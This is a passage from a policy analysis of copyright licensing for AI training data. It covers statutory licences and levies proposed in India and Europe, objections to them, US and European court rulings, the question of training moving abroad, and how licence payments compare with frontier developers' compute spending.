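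The estimate for the cost of new work is even less reliable. Peukert multiplies an estimate of what it costs to produce a song, $1.64 at today's prices, by a number of missing works. But the appendix sets the whole stock of works at about 404, which is also the model's figure for the most a user would pay. The resulting $2.2 billion is a placeholder, not an estimate of what it would cost to keep a country's writers, photographers and musicians working.

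Peukert acknowledges much of this. He describes the numbers as stylised illustrations that "are not policy advice" and provides an online tool for changing the assumptions. The ranking may well hold under many other assumptions. But the model shows only that one plausible-looking set favours a statutory licence, and it doesn't measure the size of the gain.

The model also can't show much about how royalties would affect the pace of AI development. It takes algorithmic progress and developers' decisions about when to retrain as given, according to a footnote. Data can make AI more or less valuable in the model, but a royalty can't lead a developer to cancel a training run or hire fewer researchers. Peukert expects that allowing for such effects would rarely change the ranking, unless royalties discouraged innovation very strongly, in which case the best royalty would be close to zero. People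 who fear that licensing would slow AI believe royalties would have that strong effect, so the model can't settle the disagreement with them.

*Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) also assumes that developers and copyright holders cannot negotiate over so many works, but its economic model gives a different answer. Full copyright does better than no copyright when AI would badly harm the original creators, and worse when their content matters a lot for training. A mechanism like fair use, where a court judges a use after it has happened, can give higher expected welfare than either. The court can consider the harm in a particular case, whereas a statutory royalty applies to harmless and harmful uses alike.

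### India's mandatory licence

The proposal closest to Peukert's statutory licence comes from a committee appointed by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade. *One Nation One License One Payment* (December 2025) would let developers train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed, and rightsholders couldn't refuse. Developers would pay a percentage of their revenue from the resulting AI systems. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, and the courts could review it.

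A new non-profit body would collect the money and pass it to one collecting society or similar organisation for each class of work. Each organisation would pay its own members and non-members who register their works. The scheme would therefore cover a country's whole repertoire with one payment, which no voluntary society has done for AI.

The committee rejected both the free exception for text and data mining that most technology companies had asked for and the voluntary licences that the content industry unanimously wanted. It thought opt-outs would mainly help large owners, because small creators may not know that they can opt out and can't check whether developers comply. Full disclosure of training data would help them check, but the committee feared it would burden developers too much. Nasscom, India's technology industry association, dissented. It wanted free mining, with a machine-readable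 opt-out for open web pages and contract terms to protect everything else.

Developers would pay only once they launched a product commercially, according to Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model* (2025). This timing matters for the pace of development because a royalty due after launch adds nothing to the cost of a training run, although it does reduce what the developer can expect to earn from it. BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India* notes that the royalties would also be retrospective, so companies could owe money for models they have already trained. The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation, an Indian research centre, objected to the retrospective royalties in its comments on the plan.

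The plan has since lost momentum. On 24 July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI an interim injunction against OpenAI (Thyagarajan, *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, Bar and Bench). Justice Amit Bansal held provisionally that OpenAI's training on ANI's articles counted as fair dealing, India's counterpart to fair use. The judge also thought it would be "economically unviable" to develop a language model that needed licences from many sources. That objection has less force against the committee's plan, which would need only one licence. But if the provisional view on fair dealing stands, the plan would make developers pay for something they can already do for free.

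The ruling isn't final and doesn't mean that developers never need a licence. OpenAI itself is contesting part of it, arguing that Indian copyright law can't cover training on servers abroad, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI challenges Indian copyright law's reach over AI training done abroad* (2026). The committee's second paper, on the ownership of AI-generated works, was due by February, but Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that nobody had yet prepared it.

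### Levy proposals in Europe

In March 2026 Mistral, the French developer of AI models, called for a European levy on AI revenue to pay for content. Reports of the rate it proposed differ. European developers have to respect opt-outs when they train in the EU, while many of their competitors train elsewhere. A levy on everyone who sells AI in Europe would cost Mistral money, but it would give the company legal certainty, and its American rivals would have to pay too.

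Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) develops the idea in more detail. Open Future, a European digital policy organisation, published it on 10 November after consulting Mistral and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs, among others. Any company that sells access to a model trained on publicly available content would pay a percentage of its EU revenue from those sales into a single European fund, wherever the company was based and wherever it had trained the model. OpenAI's argument in India about servers abroad would therefore carry less weight, because the payment would depend on sales in the EU. A company could still avoid paying by leaving the EU market.

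In exchange, owners of publicly available content would lose their current right under EU law to opt out of commercial mining. Creators couldn't waive their claim to payment, and collecting societies would have to manage it for them. Most of the money would go to creators and other rightsholders, with a guaranteed minimum for authors and performers. A fixed share would go to libraries, archives, museums, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects, which get no payment in Peukert's model even though developers train heavily on the material they look after.

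The mechanism would exempt research and the release of open-source models, with a charge only when somebody sold access to such a model. These exemptions matter to small developers, as does the choice of a percentage over a flat fee. Peukert would also exempt non-commercial research, but would charge for products that later came out of it. Open Future admits it hasn't settled where to draw the line for open models or how large each share of the fund should be.

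The paper responds to a European Commission consultation on copyright. The Commission wants to improve pay for creators and make it easier for AI companies to access protected content. Open Future argues that these aims conflict as long as developers and owners make individual deals, because stronger opt-outs restrict access and broader exceptions leave creators unpaid. One compulsory payment in return for access could serve both aims. Mistral's levy and Open Future's mechanism are still only ideas for the Commission to consider.

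### Objections to removing the right to refuse

The European Parliament prefers voluntary licensing. Its *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) came from the committee that had requested Peukert's study, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It calls on the Commission to help each sector set up voluntary collective licences and insists that developers respect an owner's refusal. It opposes giving developers a "global licence" to train in exchange for a flat-rate payment. Like Open Future, it wants EU copyright law to apply to every model on the European market, wherever the training took place.

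The full Parliament approved the report in March, with 460 of 610 votes in favour, according to a reader's comment beneath Wolters Kluwer's *European Parliament Study Recommends Statutory Licensing as the Optimal Copyright Framework*. The resolution doesn't bind the Commission, but the Parliament would have to agree to most changes in EU copyright law, so many members would have to change their minds for a compulsory licence to pass. There is some room for compromise. A percentage of revenue is not quite a flat-rate payment, and the report suggests that societies could license AI uses of news for all publishers except those that preferred their own deals.

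Owners have reasons to refuse besides money. A journalist may not want a model to compete with their newspaper, and a composer may object to song generators altogether. American judges raised a similar concern in 2001, when they declined to impose a compulsory licence in the case against the file-sharing service Napster because copyright holders would lose control over their work and the chance to negotiate. Peukert replies that AI creates far more value for the public than file-sharing did. He argues that owners who refuse ignore the harm to everyone else from a model with less representative data. This is a fair point when the refusals cover large groups of similar works, but one composer's refusal hardly affects a model. His calculations also put no value on consent itself.

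Open Future's partial answer is that owners would keep control over access, so anything behind a paywall would stay outside the scheme and need a licence. Owners could also still negotiate over retrieval. This works well for a newspaper with subscribers but less well for an illustrator who has to show pictures publicly to find clients. It also gives owners a reason to restrict access to material that is open today.

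Without a right to refuse, contributors would also lose their main way to influence what developers build. A legislature could write limits on use into the scheme, but Peukert, the Indian committee and Open Future concentrate on access and payment. If payment by law redirects AI development at all, it will mostly be through what the money funds.

Compulsory licences also have to fit the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. Under its three-step test, a country may limit an author's control over copying only in certain special cases, and only if the limit does not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests. The Parliament's report says that any new exception for AI must pass this test. A licence that covers every published work and every commercial developer does not look much like a special case. As more publishers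 sell training licences, training also looks more like normal exploitation of a work.

Payment helps with the third step, because fair compensation reduces the harm to authors, but it doesn't satisfy the other two. Open Future would leave out paywalled works, which goes some way towards protecting normal exploitation. The Berne Convention also forbids countries to make copyright depend on formalities, so foreign authors might be able to challenge India's rule that creators must register to be paid. Peukert's study largely bypasses these legal limits, according to Wolters Kluwer's summary, but a companion legal study for the Parliament also recommended a compulsory payment.

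Arul George Scaria, a law professor at the National Law School of India University, objects that India's plan is a tax labelled as a licence. A statutory licence normally covers something that would otherwise be illegal, such as a radio station playing a song without permission. If training is already legal, a developer gets nothing in return for the payment. Scaria would accept an openly declared AI tax that benefited everyone, but expects India's scheme to pay mainly large music labels and publishers. This criticism also applies to Peukert's argument, because a royalty that goes to the owner of a back catalogue may not lead anybody to write a new book. A pure tax might avoid the Berne problem, since it would leave owners with whatever rights they already had.

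The remaining objection is that officials will choose the wrong rate. Peukert thinks setting it slightly too high is much safer than setting it too low. In his calibration, a royalty pool twice as large as necessary would cost society less than $1 billion a year, because users would pay more but hardly use AI any less. A pool that funded only half of the missing work would cost roughly $10 billion, because the data would become outdated. But these figures assume intense competition and a strong need for fresh work. Too high a rate would do more damage if developers had more market power, and too low a rate would hardly matter if models needed little new material.

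Officials also cannot directly observe the right rate. They would need to know how much new work creators would produce without payment, what additional work would cost, and how much that work would improve the models. Peukert recommends that regulators require developers to report on their training data and how often they retrain, and that researchers get access to data on creators' earnings. In the meantime, both sides would fight over the rate, as they have for decades over music royalties and private copying levies. *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments*, a critique of the Indian plan, predicts litigation over whether the official rate matches a work's market value. Such disputes would be hard to resolve because a compulsory licence removes the voluntary deals that would show that value.

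## The case that licensing would slow AI or move it abroad

Many AI developers, US officials and copyright scholars oppose paid licensing, whether contributors bargain for it or a law imposes it. They expect it to slow AI development in countries that require it and to help countries that don't.

OpenAI told a House of Lords inquiry, in evidence published in January 2024, that nobody could train today's leading models without copyrighted material, because copyright covers nearly everything people write, including forum posts and scraps of code. In March 2025, the company told the White House that the race with China would effectively be over if Chinese developers had unrestricted access to data while American developers lost fair use. In July 2025, President Trump argued that developers couldn't be expected to pay for every article and book their models learn from, and that China doesn't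 pay for them.

The Justice Department made a similar case in its September 2026 brief in the OpenAI litigation. According to *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026), the department's lawyers told the judge that requiring "paid licensing" would put American AI companies at a competitive disadvantage. They also described AI as critical to national security, according to *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026).

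The argument about China is that licensing would make training more expensive for American developers, or leave them with less data, while Chinese developers kept training on the same works for free. The American lead would then shrink, and with it an advantage in military and intelligence uses. The burden on American developers is the most doubtful step, because a small cost wouldn't change the lead much. It is plausible but not certain that Chinese developers would keep training for free. China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, forbid developers to infringe intellectual property rights in training, so the argument depends on Beijing not enforcing them strictly.

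### Why clearing rights would be slow

Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey made an early scholarly version of this case in their 2021 law review article "Fair Learning". According to Sag (2025), in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale*, they argued that training should generally be fair use, partly because getting permission is impractical and partly because requiring it would bias AI systems towards data that is cheap to obtain. A model restricted in this way might do well on questions about out-of-copyright books and poorly on questions about current medicine.

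If a law required permission for every work, a developer starting from a crawl of the web would have to work out who owns each page, and many pages carry no reliable ownership information. The rights can be unclear even for a book with a known author. In her lecture slides *Generative AI* (2025), the Berkeley law professor Pamela Samuelson asks whether the author or the publisher holds the training rights if they signed their contract before anyone had thought of AI training. The answer may depend on the wording of each contract.

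The developer would then have to negotiate. Sag, a law professor who defends unlicensed training, argues that a single work adds so little to a model that negotiating for it separately would cost more than the work is worth. Only owners of large collections are worth approaching, and even they don't have enough text. The New York Times would need about 316,000 years to produce the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train Llama 3.

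That comparison is a little unfair to collective bargaining, which exists to combine many owners. Ten thousand newspapers the size of the New York Times, each with about 32 years of back issues, would together have enough text, but there aren't that many newspapers so large. Sag adds that newspaper text alone would lack the variety a general model needs.

Collecting societies could reduce the number of negotiations, but outside music few are ready to do so. Samuelson doubts that the Copyright Clearance Center and similar bodies hold enough rights to license training on the scale required. They also lack usable files of the works, which developers want as well as permission. This is one reason developers deal directly with publishers. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research centre, adds that some owners would stay outside any collective. Wolters Kluwer notes that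 a new collective scheme in Europe could make developers pay twice for works they had already licensed directly.

Biga (2026) argues in *The Battle for Data* that a universal licensing requirement could create a "tragedy of the anticommons", in which so many owners hold a veto over a resource that nobody gets to use it. Scientific publishing has the opposite problem. A few large publishers own much of the literature, so developers can easily find the owners but have little bargaining power against them. *Limitations of current copyright frameworks for large language models* warns that only a few rich institutions might be able to afford models built on scientific papers.

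Google's book-scanning project shows how long a collective solution can take. The Authors Guild sued Google in 2005, and the two sides later proposed a settlement that would have worked much like an extended collective licence. Google could have sold access to every book whose owner didn't opt out, paying 63% of the revenue to a registry for rightsholders. A judge rejected the settlement in 2011, six years after the suit was filed, and a delay that long would span several generations of AI models. The U.S. Copyright Office later proposed a collective licence for the same purpose, and most responses were hostile.

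### Permission and payment

Publishers reply that they never proposed to license the whole internet. Stratton (2025), in *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees*, argues that professionally published works have identifiable owners who already sell licences, and that developers chose speed over compliance with the law. Stratton used to work for the American publishers' association. Sag answers that the existing deals are weaker evidence than they seem, because in many of them developers are paying for reliable access to a site, or for the right to summarise articles in answers. Reddit, for example, couldn't sue a developer for copying its users' posts, because the users own the copyright.

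The U.S. Copyright Office takes a position between the two sides. It distinguishes a music model that can produce simple jingles from a language model that competes on advanced reasoning. A developer could plausibly license everything the jingle model needs, but nobody has shown that this is possible for the language model.

Samuelson's 2026 paper in PNAS examines whether collective licensing could work for generative AI, including through payments set by law and levies on commercial products. *At the boundary* (Ho, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the issue, summarises the paper as finding prohibitive transaction costs. Large publishers may reach deals by themselves, but individual authors face costs too high for collective licensing to be feasible without outside intervention. In her slides, Samuelson also doubts that Congress would pass a compulsory licence or that anyone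 could measure what each work contributes to a general model. She expects a scheme to cost more to run than it would pay out.

Sag illustrates the problem with the music society ASCAP, which pays members by cheque only if they have earned at least $100 and by bank transfer only if they have earned at least $1. ASCAP can work out what each member has earned because it has data on which songs people play. Nobody can reliably trace which works shaped a model's answer, so Sag thinks an equivalent society for language models would have to share its money equally. If it had $1 billion for 100 million contributors, each would get $10. That is enough for a bank transfer, but the society would first have to find and verify all of them for much less than $10 each.

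These are serious objections to collective payment, but they don't all predict slower AI. Unknown owners and missing permissions would delay a developer only if the law required permission before training. Under a levy, the cost of finding people and distributing the money would come out of the fund, which would leave less for contributors but wouldn't delay training. Sag says that such a society would operate more like a tax, which is what supporters of a levy want. Malone and Pasquale, in *Copyright Law Wasn't Built for the AI Era*, are more optimistic about administration because workable payment schemes have emerged for earlier technologies.

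### Estimates of the economic cost

Biga, an economist at Krakow University of Economics, estimated the harm in *The Battle for Data*, written for the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, and funded by Meta. In its central scenario, letting developers mine all works without restriction would add €1.2 trillion to the EU's GDP by 2035. Keeping the current opt-out would preserve €942 billion of this, or 79%, compared with a rule that required permission in advance. The remaining €258 billion would be lost by letting owners opt out.

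These figures hold only if a permission rule would leave the EU with none of the €1.2 trillion, which is a very strong assumption. Biga also warns that strict rules would drive developers to other countries, but European companies could then still buy the resulting models and use them to become more productive. Europe might lose the developers' profits and jobs, but not the whole benefit of AI. The estimate is therefore a scenario and doesn't measure the effect of any actual licensing rule.

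Biga makes two further arguments that don't depend on these numbers. The first is that European developers have planned and invested around the current exception, and replacing it would take years of legislation during which nobody would know the rules. That objection applies to any reform, including a good one. The second is that charging fees while the industry is young could prevent it from earning the profits that might later pay creators. This argument is stronger against a fixed fee than against a percentage of revenue, which costs a young company little until it has customers.

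Comparing growth in countries with and without mining exceptions would give a measurement instead of a scenario, but any difference could easily have another cause. A government that passes an exception to attract technology companies may also be increasing its research budget or responding to an industry that was already growing. The effect is especially hard to isolate in Europe, because every EU member had to adopt the same rules by June 2021, which leaves few similar countries for comparison.

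A convincing test would compare similar countries before and after only some of them changed the law, and would check whether fields that rely on data mining grew faster than fields that don't. Even then, an increase in research papers or start-ups would be weak evidence about frontier models. University researchers write many of the papers, and EU law gives them a separate exception that rights holders can't opt out of.

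### Whether American developers need a licence

Licensing can slow American developers only if they have to buy licences or choose to, and court rulings on whether they have to have been mixed. In Bartz v. Anthropic, decided in June 2025, federal judge William Alsup in California held that training on books was fair use because its purpose was so different from that of the books. He also held that buying printed books and scanning them was fair, but that keeping about seven million pirated copies in a library was not. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. Under the ruling, developers can buy and scan one copy of any book in print, which is a cheap alternative to a licence.

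In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but mainly because the authors brought no evidence of "market dilution", the theory that a flood of AI-generated books could reduce sales of human ones. Chhabria expected most training on copyrighted works to be unlawful where authors could prove such dilution. In its brief, the Justice Department calls the theory "deeply flawed" because it counts harm from works that don't infringe anyone's copyright. Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, largely agrees with the department, which wants courts to judge training separately from any infringing output.

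Both judges rejected the argument that training was unfair because it deprived authors of licence fees. The argument is circular, since authors would lose fees only if developers needed a licence. But courts have sometimes accepted a version of it. Samuelson recounts the case against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles. The court found the copying unfair, partly because the Copyright Clearance Center had begun to offer licences, which made permission practical to get. The mere existence of a working collective licence for AI training could therefore weaken developers' claim to fair use. This would make organising more valuable to contributors, though the 2025 rulings suggest they can't rely on that.

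On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit became the first appeals court to rule on AI training, and it sided with the copyright owner. It upheld a judgment for Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, against Ross Intelligence. Ross had trained a legal search engine on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the court held that copyright protected 2,243 of the headnotes and that using them to build a rival product wasn't fair use.

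The decision doesn't settle the question for frontier models, because the court stressed that it wasn't deciding a generative AI case. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect the court's reasoning to be tested in such cases soon. If courts extend it to them, the greatest risk will fall on specialised products that compete with their sources, such as a medical model trained on a medical reference service. That would redirect AI development more than slow it.

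Ross is the clearest example of copyright stopping an AI company. It closed in 2021, five years before the appeal ended, citing the cost of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Because litigation ruined it rather than a licence fee, an affordable collective licence might have helped a company like Ross, if Westlaw had been willing to license a competitor at all. Williams (2026) reports in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that the law on training was still unsettled overall on 5 November.

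### Whether training can move

Each country's copyright law governs copying within its own borders, so a developer that dislikes the rules in one country can rent computers in another and train there, without moving its staff or giving up its customers. Japan and Singapore both have broad exceptions for computer analysis that copyright holders can't opt out of. Lawyers call moving training abroad in this way arbitrage, and Samuelson lists it among the obstacles to collective licensing.

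Training abroad can let AI developers avoid needing licences under British copyright law. Commercial developers have less freedom to copy works in Britain than in the EU. Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company, over its image generator, but dropped its main claim about training because it couldn't show any training had happened in Britain. The High Court then ruled that bringing a model trained on copyrighted works into the country was not an infringement, according to EIP's *Sustainable models content licensing for generative AI training*. A British collecting society therefore has little to sell to a developer that trains abroad, unless the developer needs access to its members' files.

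In GEMA v OpenAI, brought by Germany's music society, a Munich court reached a result less favourable to developers. It found in November 2025 that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and therefore contained copies of them, which the EU's mining exception didn't cover. If other courts agree, a developer couldn't avoid European law by training in Texas, because it would bring the copies into Europe with the model. Both the British and the German decisions came from lower courts, and the value of moving abroad depends largely on which view prevails.

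The EU's highest court may not decide soon whether EU copyright can protect authors against AI training carried out outside the Union. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar examined the question in his opinion of 3 November 2026 on a Hungarian publisher's case against Google over its Gemini chatbot (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). Such opinions are influential but don't bind the court. He considers the training questions hypothetical, because nothing suggests that Google trained on the publisher's articles, and he calls some of his views on them provisional. The judges could leave the issue for another case.

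He does say that training involves copying works. He also says that the Berne Convention's three-step test doesn't require a narrower reading of the mining exception, which helps developers who train in Europe. But he thinks that a chatbot that retrieves news articles to answer questions uses them online, and that EU law can regulate this without reaching beyond its territory. A developer could therefore avoid European rules on training by moving its computers out of Europe, but still have to deal with European publishers over retrieval.

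The EU has also tried to remove the advantage of moving. The AI Act requires developers that sell general-purpose models in Europe to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs. Recital 106 says this applies wherever the training took place, so that no developer gains an advantage by training under weaker rules. *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts the EU's approach with the American position. But a recital explains a law and doesn't itself create obligations, so courts could still decide that the Act doesn't extend EU copyright law beyond Europe.

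The predictions that licensing would slow AI and that it would move AI abroad weaken each other. If training can move easily, licensing rules in one country will hardly slow frontier AI. They will mostly change where training happens, and contributors in that country will have little leverage. If training can't move, contributors can win more, but the risk of delay is greater. Opponents of licensing can't make both arguments at full strength about the same country. Easy relocation also makes copyright a poor tool for people who want to slow frontier AI.

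The main exception is a rule adopted by the United States, where the best-known frontier developers are based. Moving would be harder for them than for a small European company, because they have built much of their computing capacity at home and governments may restrict where it can be moved.

The risk that AI developers will move abroad can also be an argument for collective licensing. According to *A literature review of “lawful” text and data mining*, Martin Senftleben, a copyright scholar in Amsterdam, warns that if Europe fails to develop cheap licensing on a large scale, training may shift to other regions and European creators would lose the revenue.

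### Charging for the market

The main reply to the argument that licensing would move AI abroad is that a levy could apply to any developer selling in a market, wherever it trained its models, as Open Future's proposed EU levy would. A developer could then avoid paying only by giving up its customers there.

There is some historical evidence on whether companies would do that. Australia and Canada have both passed laws that make large platforms bargain with news publishers. These laws cover links and articles on search engines and social networks, not AI training, so they are only an analogy.

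Australia's 2021 law lets the government designate a platform, which must then negotiate with publishers. Publishers may bargain as a group, and if the talks fail, an arbitrator chooses between the two sides' final offers. Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country but signed deals with publishers instead. Facebook, now Meta, blocked news for about a week while parliament considered the bill, then restored it after the government softened the text. It also signed deals, and these agreements helped both companies avoid designation. In March 2024 Meta said it wouldn't renew its deals.

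Canada passed a similar law in June 2023, and that August Meta began removing news from Facebook and Instagram there. Google also threatened to remove news, but in November it agreed to pay C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation, to be exempt from bargaining with individual publishers. This arrangement is close to a levy, with a single organisation distributing the money.

Their different responses fit how much each company needed the material. People use search engines to find things, including news. Meta said that news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds, so it had little to lose by removing it. Both companies kept their main business in both countries, and each decided whether the disputed content was worth the price.

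A similar bargaining law for AI would probably lead some developers to drop the contributors it covered. They could stop retrieving a newspaper's articles almost at once and leave them out of the next training run, although existing models would keep what they had learned. This would redirect AI more than slow it, and the newspaper would be paid nothing, like the Canadian publishers who had hoped for payments from Meta.

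A levy on all AI revenue is harder to avoid. Meta could escape the Canadian law by not showing news, but a levy would apply whichever sources a developer used. A developer would have to leave the market or pass the charge on to customers. Few companies would leave a market as large as the EU over a charge of a few percent. A threat to leave would be more credible in a small country or at a high rate. A developer could also stay in a market but delay new products there.

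Charging AI companies for selling in a market is a weaker answer to the argument about China. A Chinese developer that sold in Europe would pay the same rate as an American one, so the levy wouldn't give either an unfair advantage there. But neither a European nor an American levy would apply to what Chinese companies earn in China or to the Chinese government's use of their models. Under Open Future's design, a European company that downloaded a free Chinese model and ran it on its own computers would also pay nothing, because nobody would have sold it access.

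## What paid data would add to the cost of a frontier model

Whether paying for data would slow a frontier developer depends on how large the payments are relative to the developer's current spending, and on how fast that spending is growing. Both the spending and its growth rate have risen so quickly that estimates from 2024 are now mostly out of date.

### What developers spend now

The best-known estimate of training costs comes from a 2024 paper by Ben Cottier and colleagues, which found that the cost of hardware and energy for the final training run, the one that produces the released model, had grown by a factor of 2.4 each year since 2016. A summary of the paper by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, put hardware at 47–67% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4, with research staff accounting for most of the rest. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated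 in November) gives a faster growth rate of 3.5 times a year since 2020.

Estimates of the cost of a single frontier training run in 2026 differ severalfold. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario analysis, puts it at roughly $1.5 billion. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates hundreds of millions of dollars for 2026 models and $1 billion to $3 billion for those of late 2027. Both papers extrapolate from past trends because the leading American developers don't publish the cost of individual runs.

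The final training run is also a small part of the cost of developing a model. Developers first run experiments, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) compute spending in 2024, or $500 million out of $5 billion. The shares were about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that published their accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. These estimates are very uncertain, but at all three companies the final runs cost much less than the research behind them.

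Epoch AI has also worked out how three companies divided their total spending in 2025. The Anthropic figures come from a news report on the company's projections late in the year, so they are less certain than those for the other two companies.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
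| Compute for R&D | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including everything else | 15% | 23% |
| Everything else | | 27% | 15% |

Anthropic's October 2026 IPO filing shows that it spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, nearly four times as much as a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of that went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). Anthropic therefore spent more on research compute in those six months than in the whole of 2025.

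Anthropic's compute bill reached $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or 58% of revenue (TMTPost, *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*, 2026). That is a rate of about $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

None of these breakdowns has a line for data. Licence fees and payments to outside annotators probably fall under "everything else", which at Anthropic also covers every salary. So data can't have taken more than 30% of Anthropic's spending in 2025, and it almost certainly took far less. AI model developers paid the expert-recruiting company Mercor about $560 million in the first half of 2026, about 6% of what Anthropic alone spent on compute in the same months. Developers also buy from Mercor's rivals, so the total for expert work is larger, but paid data is still a small expense.

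### Licence deals and the authors' settlement

Published licence deals are small beside these sums. The $60 million a year that Google pays for Reddit's posts would cover about half a day of Anthropic's compute. *The Wall Street Journal* valued OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, which owns the newspaper, at more than $250 million over five years. It also reported that Amazon would pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. Twenty deals the size of Reddit's would cost a developer $1.2 billion a year, about 3% of what Anthropic now spends on compute.

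Most of these contracts cover whole archives or feeds and include uses besides training, so they give no price per work. Books are easier to compare. Microsoft's deal with HarperCollins covers a limited selection of older non-fiction and pays $5,000 a title for a three-year licence.

The largest sum that any developer has agreed to pay over training data is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, to which a federal judge in San Francisco gave final approval on 20 July 2026 (Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026)). It covers about 480,000 books, or roughly $3,100 a book. The judge set aside about $101.5 million for the authors' lawyers, as Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* reports, which leaves about $2,900 a book. Anthropic paid an instalment of $450 million on 19 August, and the next is due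 by 25 September 2027, or earlier if the company raises enough money, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

The settlement is a poor guide to what a licence would cost, because it resolved piracy claims. It releases Anthropic from claims over past conduct and gives it no right to future training. The amount also reflects what the authors might have won at trial, since American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully copies. Anthropic still defends its use of training data as fair use in its IPO filing, but warns investors that it could be liable for copyright infringement (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*).

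No one could pay the settlement's price for a whole training corpus either. Anthropic reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text for Claude Opus 5. At about three-quarters of a word per token, 10 trillion tokens is 7.5 trillion words, or the length of 107 million novels of 70,000 words. At $3,000 each, those novels would cost about $320 billion, around four times Anthropic's present yearly revenue. The 480,000 books in the settlement would supply less than half of one percent of the text.

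### A few percent of revenue

A levy would cost a successful developer more than the deals signed so far. *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October, so a 3% levy on all of it would come to $2.4 billion a year. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's revenue was running at over $40 billion a year in August, so the same levy would come to at least $1.2 billion a year.

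Proposals such as Open Future's would apply a levy only to European sales. If a fifth of Anthropic's revenue came from the EU, a 3% levy on that share would cost the company about $490 million a year, roughly as much as eight Reddit deals.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $17.0 billion and made an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A 3% levy on its worldwide revenue would have added $509 million in costs and nearly doubled the loss. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. The rented compute alone cost about ten times as much as the levy would have.

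Compute took 58% of revenue that quarter, so each percentage point of a levy on revenue would equal about 1.7% of the compute bill. The levy would be larger relative to compute spending for a developer with large sales and little research, and smaller for one that spends heavily before it has customers, which would owe almost nothing.

### Paying people to write the text again

*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) gives the highest estimate, based on a thought experiment in which people are paid to write a model's training text from scratch. It prices the text by word count, ignoring quality, and assumes that writers type 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries. At that rate, a thousand words cost about $2.14, a 70,000-word novel about $150, and a trillion words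 about $2.1 billion.

Kandpal and Raffel applied this rate to 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, and compared the result with each model's training cost, estimated using Cottier's method. The text would have cost at least 10 times as much as the training for every model, and usually no more than 1,000 times as much. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, which was unusually cheap to train.

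The estimates are deliberately low, to avoid any accusation of exaggeration. The same method would put the cost of writing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but its publisher spent $32 million on the fifteenth edition, not counting printing.

Kandpal and Raffel also compared the bill with the annual revenue of ten developers. It exceeded 10% of revenue for eight of them, including three for which it exceeded total revenue. They concluded that only the wealthiest companies could pay, and suggested royalties instead of upfront payment.

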